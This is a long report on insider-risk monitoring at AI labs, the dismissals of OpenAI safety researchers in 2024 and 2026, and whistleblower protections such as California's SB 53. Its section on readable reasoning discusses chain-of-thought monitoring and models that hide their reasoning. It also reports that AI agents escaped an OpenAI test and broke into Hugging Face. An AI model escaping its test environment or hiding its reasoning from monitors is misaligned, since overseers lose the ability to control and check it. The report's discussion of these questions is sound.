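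Axios' *U.S. AI companies face daunting espionage risks* (2024) reported that Google and Microsoft had run counter-espionage programmes for years, but that some smaller firms "just haven't thought about it at all", according to a lawyer who advised them. Euro2day's *Σκανάρει υπαλλήλους η Silicon Valley, φόβοι για κατασκοπεία από Κίνα*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Google and OpenAI had both stepped up their screening of employees and recruits by June 2024.

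The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, shows why a check at hiring isn't enough. According to the indictment, he began uploading confidential files to his own account in May 2022, and a Chinese company recruited him the following month. HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies* reports that a colleague scanned his entry badge for him while he was working in China. Google caught him when he transferred files to a personal account from there, which only monitoring could record, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Even the best background check in 2019 would probably have found nothing, because he began taking files three years later.

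Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. In the filing for its 2026 stock-market listing, it told investors that it had already been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of them. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, it also warned that outsiders might pressure employees to share sensitive data. Companies list every conceivable risk in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning about pressure on employees shows little about how often this happens. The statement about false identities is stronger evidence because Anthropic was describing something that had happened.

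Anthropic warns in its US privacy notice that it may be unable to employ an applicant who withholds information it needs.

### The people who watch the staff

Anthropic hired 33 people for counter-intelligence functions in 2026, up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to Revelio Labs, which tracks hiring. OpenAI's count rose from nine to 22 in a year, and the chipmaker Nvidia hired 16. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reproduces these figures, which Reuters compiled. They are a rough measure of the growth in staff monitoring, because some of these people track foreign hackers and both AI companies were growing quickly anyway. But Revelio describes such hiring at the leading AI firms as new, and most of the salaries run from $200,000 to $500,000.

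Many of the recruits come from government. In 2024 OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, on its board. In 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs and has a former deputy director of the CIA on an advisory council.

Job advertisements describe the work in more detail. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, summarises several of them. OpenAI wants a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US government clearance, who can assemble evidence from system logs, access records, device forensics and interviews. Anthropic wants an insider-risk investigator to handle technical alerts, run inquiries from start to finish and conduct "sensitive interviews" with staff. Both companies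 name three kinds of monitoring software:

- a system that collects security logs from across the company
- software that watches for sensitive data leaving it
- behaviour analytics, which flag anyone who departs from their usual pattern.

The software that monitors staff behaviour matters most for critics. Suppose a safety researcher suspects that her company skipped a test it had promised to run. She opens thirty old evaluation reports in one evening, exports two of them and messages a former colleague. Someone stealing files to take to a competitor might do the same things and trigger the same alert, so an investigator has to work out whether she is a critic or a thief. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 after a leak inquiry of this sort.

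A company that runs a popular chatbot may also hold the private questions that its employees and their families have typed into it, a source of evidence that few other employers have. Investigators in the Alfozan case examined questions that someone had typed into a chatbot. OpenAI says it used its own models to help identify Alfozan.

Engineers are easier to monitor than their bosses. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 after admitting an affair with a woman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Nvidia's board does not think the affair compromised company secrets, and China denies any espionage. A recruiter of security chiefs told Reuters that "security teams don't have a veto" (*Help wanted*, The Straits Times). If an employee accuses an executive of breaking a safety commitment, the insider-risk team may well work for that executive.

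### What outside advisers want

The best-known advice comes from RAND, which published a scale of five security levels for model weights in 2024. At the first level a developer could stop amateurs, at the third it could probably stop criminal syndicates and rogue insiders, and at the fifth it could resist top-priority operations by the most capable states. Among other measures, RAND urged developers to give fewer people access to the weights, keep them on a few closely monitored systems, and set up insider-threat programmes.

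Controls on model weights need not silence critics, because someone who wants to show that a company skipped a test needs the test records, not the weights. Security conflicts with dissent when a company extends the same secrecy to emails, evaluation results and internal discussion, or punishes people for keeping copies of them.

Some advisers recommend looking further into the private lives of recruits and staff. Michael Evanoff, the security chief of the technology company Verkada and a former assistant secretary of state, recommends that companies with national security work examine recruits' finances, social contacts and social media, and give polygraph tests if necessary. He would also check employees' finances regularly, according to Huxiu. A 1988 federal law bars most private employers from using polygraphs to screen applicants, so companies could not simply adopt all his recommendations.

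Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* sets out a more careful plan for foreign staff. About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, so excluding them would do great damage. The article proposes that labs match the checks to the access:

| Employee's access | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Most jobs | Immigration status and government watch lists |
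| Querying unreleased models, or testing them for weapons or hacking ability | Travel to, and contacts and business ties with, certain countries |
| Moving model weights or disabling safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and factors from the federal clearance guidelines |

This is fairer than judging people by nationality, and it would leave most employees alone. But the safety staff who test models for dangerous abilities would face deeper vetting than most of their colleagues, and they are among those best placed to notice a broken commitment. The article also recommends logging everything staff type into internal models and everything the models produce. It describes no appeal for an employee who fails the vetting.

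Labs can also promise too little security. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a critic's claim that Anthropic quietly dropped a commitment to give its more dangerous models strong protection against insiders. The critic is generally hostile to the company, but if the claim is right, an employee could have objected on safety grounds that controls on colleagues were too weak.

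### Whether the government requires vetting

No general American rule seems to require AI companies to vet their employees. Anyone who handles classified material under a contract, however, needs a government clearance and is subject to the procedures that come with it. Other official actions in 2026 stop short of requiring vetting.

On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with AI companies and guard the most advanced models from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). The agencies' help includes "assisting with personnel vetting" for companies that want it. In September six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord promising "four layers of controls and audits" meant to ensure that models behave as intended, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation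 of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

Export law comes closest to requiring such checks. When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, and the company may need a licence. Companies in other industries therefore write technology control plans, and the Commerce Department's guidance lists personnel screening as something the department looks for in them. The rule applies only to controlled technology, but a model that can answer questions about weapons might produce some on request.

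On 12 June the department used this power to require Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the order on 30 June. These employees lost access for 18 days because of their citizenship and, as with the memorandum against Zaid, had no individual finding to contest.

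According to Just Security, officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea from a June executive order after companies objected. The idea could return. In October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that has 120 days to recommend how government and industry should respond to AI threats. Its charter, as described in N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, is broad enough to cover vetting. The charter also calls for a report on risks to civil liberties.

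### How a lab's decision differs from a clearance decision

The checks at labs increasingly resemble government vetting, but the employee's position is much weaker.

| | Government clearance | Access at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Thirteen published guidelines | No lab seems to have published its own |
| Reasons | A written statement after a denial or revocation, unless an agency head withholds it | None, unless a contract, company policy or law provides for it |
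| Appeal | A panel of at least three people, with the same exception | None, unless the company offers one |
| Investigator and judge | Usually different officials | One employer |

The Pentagon's general counsel stopped DCSA from holding hearings in cases it had investigated, but a private company normally both investigates and judges its own employees. Its insider-risk team gathers the evidence, and one of its executives decides what the evidence means.

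The table makes the government look somewhat better than it is, because the government gives a suspended employee hardly more than a lab would, as Barlow and Allen found. A lab's decision also does less lasting damage in one respect, because it doesn't put a revoked clearance on someone's record, so another company may hire them the next day.

California, where most of the leading labs are based, gives staff a right similar to a statement of reasons. An employer that hires an outside firm to compile an investigative report on someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written consent and let the person ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counter-intelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment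 candidate". His concern is reasonable, since a real spy could learn from the report what investigators knew and how they found it.

Just Security suggests two ways around the problem. Congress could override the state's procedures for a few sensitive jobs, or the government could withhold the intelligence and send the company only a recommendation about access. The second would protect secret sources, but it would leave the employee worse off than either a clearance holder or an ordinary Californian. The company could truthfully say that it had followed official advice and did not know the reasons, and the agency could say that it had not dismissed anyone. Raytheon has won a case with a similar argument, when the Fifth Circuit refused to review the Navy's decision to withdraw an employee's access.

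## The dismissals at OpenAI in 2024 and 2026

OpenAI has twice dismissed safety researchers after investigating a leak, in April 2024 and around 1 October 2026. Both times it accused them of leaking or mishandling confidential information. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of two people dismissed in 2024, and the three dismissed in 2026 say the company was punishing them for arguments they had made internally. OpenAI investigated and decided both cases itself, and no court or regulator seems to have ruled on either.

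### Aschenbrenner and the security memo

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to keep control of AI systems more intelligent than people. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, relying on the technology news site The Information, reported that the company had dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks after an internal investigation. It was not clear at the time what either man was accused of leaking.

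In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said his 2023 memo had described OpenAI's security as far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or research secrets. The colleagues and managers who first read it mostly found it useful, he said, but the human resources department gave him a formal warning when he later shared it with board members. By his account, a company lawyer questioned him before his dismissal about his views on security and his loyalty to the company, and investigators went through his work files. They found that he had sent a paper of ideas about preparing for advanced AI to three outside researchers for comment.

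He said he had checked the paper for anything sensitive, and that staff shared safety ideas with outsiders all the time. According to him, the company objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) by 2027 or 2028. It also accused him of not being forthcoming about who had received the paper, and he answered that he had not remembered at first.

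He says the company told him that the security memo was the reason he was being dismissed rather than warned. If it did, he has a strong claim under the same-decision test, because without the memo he would have kept his job. But the only public evidence of the remark is his memory of the conversation. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns "did not lead to his separation". She also disagreed with his description of the company's security, and said the company had dealt with the hacking incident and told the board about it before he joined.

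Izmailov's dismissal makes it harder to judge why Aschenbrenner was fired. Izmailov had spent time on the same team before moving to other research, and nobody seems to have linked him to the memo. If he shared something comparable, OpenAI was applying the same rule to both men, but if his alleged leak was much worse, the comparison would favour Aschenbrenner. Silicon notes that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who reportedly played a key role in the attempt to oust Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Office politics could also have counted against Aschenbrenner.

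Other staff made similar complaints about security for years, which supports his warning. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* quotes Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, as writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". This makes it more plausible that managers resented the memo, though he could have been right about security and still have broken a confidentiality rule.

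### The dispute over readable reasoning

The 2026 dismissals followed an argument about how to design AI models. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account and quotes both the researchers and the company.

Late in 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. If a model is about to cheat on a task or get around a restriction, its plan may appear there, where a person or a monitoring program can read it. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a paper urging developers to preserve this way of monitoring models. Their co-authors included Jasmine Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

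Developers can also build models that do more of their reasoning internally and write less of it down. These models may be more capable, but people can check less of their reasoning. In the summer of 2026, when staff at several AI companies were discussing such designs, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni posted a link to the draft in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

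By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. If that is accurate, he was lobbying with the knowledge of people who could have told him to stop.

The three also criticised their industry in public. AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collects some of their posts in his newsletter, thezvi. Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill everyone. Wang and 1,385 others signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and very happy that he was allowed to say so. His post is good evidence in OpenAI's favour, since it suggests that the company had tolerated his blunt public criticism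 before dismissing him.

The disagreement over secrecy was harder to settle. Companies that promise each other not to build unreadable models need a way to check that the others are keeping the promise, and the obvious way is to let an outsider inspect the designs. But a model's design, or architecture, is among a lab's most valuable secrets. When Anthropic gave an outside evaluator broad access in October, it told staff not to share its architectures.

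### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, examine the incident. Investigators used the agents' chains of thought as evidence, a practical example of the monitoring that Balesni and Korbak wanted to preserve.

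People familiar with the matter told the Journal that staff had argued over how much METR should see. OpenAI said Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing its intellectual property. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. The company settled on a limited inquiry and assigned Korbak to work with METR. He describes himself as the main technical contact.

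METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. He was now dealing with OpenAI's staff both as part of an inquiry that the company had approved and as a campaigner against model designs that it considered secret. Korbak says that he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's own Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Whether Korbak was allowed to talk to Greenblatt depends on what he told him. A message about the logs might have been part of Korbak's job, but one about Astra, OpenAI's newest model, could have been a serious breach.

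METR's report, published in late August, alarmed many people in the industry. Days later, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a public warning about human extinction.

### The leak investigation

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", but said he also worried about starting a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) stated in a letter of 9 September that OpenAI had acknowledged Astra would be less monitorable. Although that much was soon public, OpenAI had a sound commercial reason to look for the source, because a competitor would still have wanted to know how the technique worked.

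Within weeks an OpenAI official announced a leak investigation to staff. The company's global security investigations team interviewed several employees, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the employees' Signal chats with him.

Some of the three had turned on disappearing messages for those chats, a setting that makes Signal delete each message from both phones after a fixed time. An investigator can see that the setting is on, but not what the deleted messages contained. It is useful both to a leaker destroying evidence and to a careful engineer protecting old conversations from thieves. The setting also hurt the researchers, who could no longer produce the messages to show that they had kept the company's secrets.

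About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Korbak wrote on X that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him. The three also deny being the source. OpenAI does not seem to have said publicly whether it found the source, and its public statements do not accuse any of the three of that leak. It dismissed people for other conduct that it discovered or reconsidered while looking for the source.

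### The stated grounds and the answers

OpenAI first explained the dismissals publicly on 1 October, in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A spokesperson said the three had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and that the investigation had found a pattern of misconduct. The company did not name them, and most of the detail comes from the researchers' accounts of what they heard in their final meetings.

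| Ground | OpenAI's position | The researchers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved channels | It had not approved Signal, but using it was not the only reason | Korbak calls disappearing messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley |
| Contact with Greenblatt and outside safety groups | Investigators suspected Greenblatt of leaking, by Balesni's account | Talking to METR was Korbak's job. Balesni says he had permission and removed secrets first |
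| An executive's email | It told Wang, by her account, that she had repeatedly accessed the inbox, but has since said the access itself was not a problem | OpenAI gave her the access, did not remove it when she asked, and heard from her at once when she opened a sensitive email by mistake |
| A further breach of trust | "Significant", and beyond what the researchers' letter describes | They say they shared no confidential information outside the company |

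OpenAI's best-supported ground for dismissing Korbak is his use of Signal, which he does not deny. He could also talk to Greenblatt on OpenAI's own Slack, so an investigator could fairly ask why he needed a private channel as well. The researchers' letter says he was trying to build trust with the outside evaluators while the company was still working out its procedures for an unprecedented incident. That is plausible, but the messages deleted themselves, so OpenAI would have to rely heavily on his word about what they said.

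The two men describe the second ground differently from the company. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a story from NPR, Balesni says he was told he had been "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations, which he took to suggest that he had leaked intellectual property. Korbak says in his post, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, that he was told only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. He told the Journal that the company had mentioned unsanctioned channels. These versions are compatible, since how he communicated could mean the app he used, but they leave open whether OpenAI objected to what the men said or only to how they said it.

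Unlike the other cases, Wang's has no obvious connection with Greenblatt. She says OpenAI gave her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and that nearly a year before her dismissal she asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. Her phone's mail app mixed the executive's messages with her own, and in September she opened a sensitive one by mistake. She told the executive immediately and asked again for the access to be removed. Financial Express quotes her as writing that "none of this was hidden".

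A company would have good reason to dismiss someone who deliberately read an executive's private mail, and repeated access could look deliberate in a log. But if the company had no problem with the access, it must have objected to something she did with it, and it has not said what. The IT department should have a record of her first request, which an outside reviewer could easily check.

OpenAI mentioned the further breach only after the researchers had published their version, and Associated Press (2026) reported that the company did not elaborate. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI did not say whether the three had ever been told what the breach was. If they had not, they could not answer the charge, which put them in a worse position than a clearance holder whose agency has issued a statement of reasons.

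OpenAI may have respectable reasons for saying so little. It has said that it generally keeps employment matters private. A detailed accusation could also lead to a defamation claim, and describing a leaked design might leak it again. Mowshowitz suggests a less flattering explanation, that the Aschenbrenner case may have influenced this one because telling him exactly what he had done made OpenAI look worse. A company that drew that lesson would explain less the next time, whether or not it had good reasons for the dismissal.

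### The October letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leaders, including board members and the board's Safety and Security Committee. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and had communicated with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives. They also warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

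In the letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to embed outside safety auditors, and not to use the dismissals as an excuse to drop it. They also asked it to keep its most advanced models monitorable and to protect open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups, with clear rules on how employees may work with those groups. In the requests that became public, they did not ask for their jobs back or for an apology. Leaving out those demands makes the letter harder to dismiss as a bargaining move, although it was also a sensible way to get OpenAI to agree with them in public.

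In a memo to staff on 7 October, an OpenAI research leader "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. On 9 October, the company replied publicly that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In the full text, which Financial Express reproduces, OpenAI also praised their contributions to safety, said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and denied that the decisions had anything to do with raising concerns.

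OpenAI wrote in its reply, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." That claim extends beyond the 2026 case, and Aschenbrenner's account directly contradicts it. OpenAI also promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Since it dismissed the three, this implies that it did not regard their actions as good-faith mistakes, which is a serious accusation to leave unexplained.

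The company's agreement with the letter is weak evidence about its motive because, as Mowshowitz argues, OpenAI would have publicly endorsed the recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them. The statement also did not address the request for written rules on outside contacts. OpenAI said the policies were clear, while the letter said that employees could no longer tell what was allowed.

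### Congress, California and the assessors

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked it to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who shared safety information. They gave Altman until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions.

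OpenAI seems not to have published a reply. It may have answered privately, and a letter from members of Congress, unlike a subpoena, does not oblige anyone to respond. The company took three weeks to answer an earlier letter from Representative Casar, dated 10 August. In a follow-up, Casar's office (2026) called that answer insufficient because it did not include the agents' logs. That exchange gives no reason to think a reply about the dismissals would have been detailed.

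The October letter also cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly answered that tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. What happened to the two employees does not seem to be public. If they still work at OpenAI and their careers have not suffered, that would support the company's claim that it tolerates internal warnings.

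California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the agents' attacks. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, broke its own internal policies and obstructed the state's investigation. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's claim that the breach resulted from a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major lab has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested the allegations.

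The suit concerns the agents, not whether OpenAI treated the researchers fairly. It could still matter to them, because both sides may have to hand over internal records about the breach, which might show how managers regarded Korbak and METR that summer. The three do not seem to have sued OpenAI themselves or publicly announced a complaint to a regulator.

On the same day, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Korbak and Balesni had feared that the company would use their dismissals as a reason to break with METR, which has not happened. But all three regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise in September, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI published some procedures for these assessors, but there seems to be no public rule on when employees may contact them or which app they may use.

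### The four questions

The breach was partly real, though there are signs that OpenAI had tolerated such conduct before. Korbak used an app that OpenAI says it had not approved, and Wang opened an email that was not meant for her. But OpenAI left Wang's access in place for months, and the researchers say that consulting outside safety groups was normal until the week they lost their jobs. Aschenbrenner said much the same in 2024, after he too had shared a safety paper with outsiders. OpenAI had more than two years after that dispute to write an unambiguous rule. It may have done so internally, since it calls its policies clear, but it has not published one. The alleged further breach cannot be assessed.

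Public facts do not show whether OpenAI treated others in the same way. Investigators interviewed other employees, some of whom may have used Signal with outside researchers without losing their jobs. Other people may have had access to an executive's inbox. OpenAI says many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations, which suggests that contact alone does not lead to dismissal, but this statement does not cover colleagues who used Signal or spoke to the same person.

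The inquiry began after the dissent, though this shows less than it would in most cases. The three had been arguing for months by then, but the inquiry also came within weeks of a damaging news story, and almost any company would have looked for the source. The leak was about the subject of their campaign. Like the NSA employees who complained about Trailblazer, they knew about the matter and had a reason to publicise it, so it was reasonable to question them. Balesni says that in the week of his dismissal he asked colleagues why OpenAI was still haggling with outside auditors after Altman's pledge. His question cannot have prompted the inquiry, because investigators had examined the phones about a week earlier.

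OpenAI's own security team gathered the evidence, and the company has not said who made the final decision. Managers had disagreed with Korbak over METR's access, so if one of them helped decide his case, he was judged by someone he had criticised. The Safety and Security Committee is the obvious body to review the decision, since the OpenAI Foundation describes it as providing governance over safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. The committee received the researchers' letter, but there is no public sign that it has reviewed the dismissals. It is further from the dispute than the security team, but it is still part of the company's own structure and so not fully independent. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes more broadly that, for now, labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

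On the public facts, the three look more like policy critics than the "apparent whistleblowers" the House Democrats called them. They argued against a type of model and for more outside scrutiny. Korbak's complaint about METR's access comes closest to a report of misconduct, but he has not publicly claimed that restricting it was illegal. Whether they were whistleblowers affects their legal position more than the question of the company's motive, because a company can punish a policy critic under a pretext as easily as it can a whistleblower.

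The same-decision test depends on the breach OpenAI has not described. If the three disclosed the design of Astra, almost any company would have dismissed them, however popular or obedient they had been. If the breach involved little more than using Signal and a misdirected click, it is hard to see why a company that forgives good-faith mistakes did not give them a warning. It is also hard to see why OpenAI would dismiss Wang at the same hour as the two men, on a different ground, unless it saw the three as a group. But companies often hold such meetings simultaneously to stop people warning each other, so the timing alone proves little.

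OpenAI could answer much of this without revealing secrets. It could let an outside lawyer read the investigation file and say whether the three passed on confidential designs, whether they had been told of the charge, and how many other employees had used Signal with Greenblatt and kept their jobs.

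## What protects an AI employee whose access is cut

An AI company can remove an employee's access in minutes, usually without having to give her a reason or an appeal. Her main protection is a retaliation claim, which she can bring only if a statute covers both what she reported and whom she reported it to.

Suppose Hanna Brodie maintains the software that runs safety tests at a large AI developer in San Francisco. The company has publicly promised that before staff use a new model widely, it will test whether the model can carry out cyberattacks on its own. On 2 March she discovers that the test of the latest model crashed after eleven minutes and that nobody ran it again. She tells the head of safety. That evening she emails the log file to her personal account because she fears someone will delete it.

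On 9 March the company removes her access to the code repository, saying her work no longer requires it. The insider-risk team finds the email on 20 March, and a week later the company dismisses her for sending a company file outside. She did break the rule against that, and the log contains settings that a competitor could use.

### What California's AI law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal think tank, found that only OpenAI was publicly known to be in that higher-revenue group in January 2026. The group has probably grown since.

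The act protects two kinds of report. One concerns a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps make certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes control. Brodie would struggle to show such a danger because she knows that a test failed to run but not what it would have found.

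The other kind of report, about a violation of the act itself, suits her better. A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. If the company promised the cyberattack test in that framework, it broke the law by skipping it, and the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the promise appeared only in a blog post or an executive's speech, breaking it would not violate the act. The company could still violate the act if it later claimed to have run the test, because the act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

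The company may also change its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. It could tell Brodie that it had dropped the test on 25 February and had not yet published the new version. She would still have a good argument, because she needs only reasonable cause to believe that her information shows a violation, and she had that from the published version.

Protection also depends on her job. It covers employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which probably includes someone who maintains safety tests. LawAI thinks a court could read the phrase broadly enough to include most information security staff, or narrowly enough to exclude much of a safety team. The protection does not cover contractors. A California Assembly committee analysis lists their removal from the bill among the amendments.

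Brodie chose the head of safety, who is a permitted recipient because that person either has authority over her or can investigate the problem. The act also protects reports to the attorney general and any "federal authority", a phrase that may not include members of Congress. It does not protect a report to a journalist, a friend on another team or an external evaluator.

She could also have used the anonymous internal channel that large developers must provide. The company would have had to update her monthly on its investigation and share her report every quarter with its officers and directors, except any she had accused. The first update would have come about three weeks after she lost her access. Her anonymity might not have lasted, because few people would have known about the crashed test and, as LawAI points out, the act does not expressly forbid a company from looking for the person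 who made a report.

### How her claim would go in California

SB 53 forbids retaliation but does not define it. Under other employment laws, California courts have generally asked whether an action materially affected the terms or conditions of someone's job. Losing access to the repository would probably meet that test, since Brodie cannot maintain software she cannot open, but losing one folder out of forty probably would not.

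Brodie would first have to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action, and the one-week interval would help her. The company would then have to pass the same-decision test by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than an agency faces in a clearance case.

The company would have to pass that test for both the access cut and the dismissal. It could defend the access cut well if it had removed forty engineers from the repository that week under a plan written in February, but poorly if it had removed only her. Its defense of the dismissal, as with the imaginary engineer Ruth Adler, would depend heavily on whether it had treated other people who sent files home the same way.

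How the company found the email could also matter, because the act requires "legitimate, independent reasons". If the head of safety asked the insider-risk team to look into Brodie after her report, the company learned of her breach only because she had complained. She could argue that the breach is therefore not an independent reason. The company would answer that the breach was real however it was discovered. No court seems to have decided this under SB 53.

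The act does not mention taking documents. Its nearest provision concerns temporary court orders, which may not stop a company from disciplining someone for conduct "unrelated to the claim of the retaliation". Brodie would argue that the log was related because it was her evidence, but a copy in her own inbox is harder to defend than one sent to the attorney general. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a federal immunity, in force since 2016, for people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Brodie's copy went to her personal account, not to an official or a lawyer. The immunity also protects people only from being sued or prosecuted over the secret, and does not by itself protect anyone's job.

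She could get some help without waiting years. A judge can grant a temporary order when there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the act, and must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. An appeal does not suspend the order. The judge could restore her salary without restoring her access, which would meet a company's fair objection to letting someone it suspects of theft back into its systems.

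The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. If Brodie worked on a government project whose contract required the company to remove her, she might lose these protections and end up in the same position as the Raytheon employee whose case the Fifth Circuit would not examine.

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry who report a suspected violation of any law to the government or to someone with authority over them. SB 53 made it much more useful at AI companies by making it illegal for them to breach their published frameworks. If Brodie worked in sales and had seen the log by chance, she could use this statute even though she would not be a "covered employee" under SB 53. It would not protect her for reporting a danger that broke no law. The state can fine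 an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is little for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue, but LawAI notes that she could also sue for damages.

### The same facts elsewhere

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, seems to contain no whistleblower terms, so an employee there would rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Illinois's general whistleblower law would protect Brodie's report there if she believed in good faith that the skipped test created a substantial and specific danger, even if no AI-specific law covered it.

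| Law | Is cutting access alone retaliation? | Does it cover a broken voluntary promise? | Does it protect taking documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Probably, if the cut harms her without justification | Only if the company also breached the AI Act or another listed EU law | Largely, unless getting them was a crime in itself |
| New York and Illinois general statutes | Probably, if the cut seriously affects her job | Only if it broke a law or created a substantial and specific danger | Not expressly |
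| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Probably | Only if it broke a law or left a substantial and specific danger unaddressed | It protects reports to officials or within the company, which an email to herself is not |

The two state laws protect reports of a wider range of dangers than SB 53 does. According to LawAI, New York protects reports of significant harm to even one person, while SB 53 requires a risk to more than fifty people.

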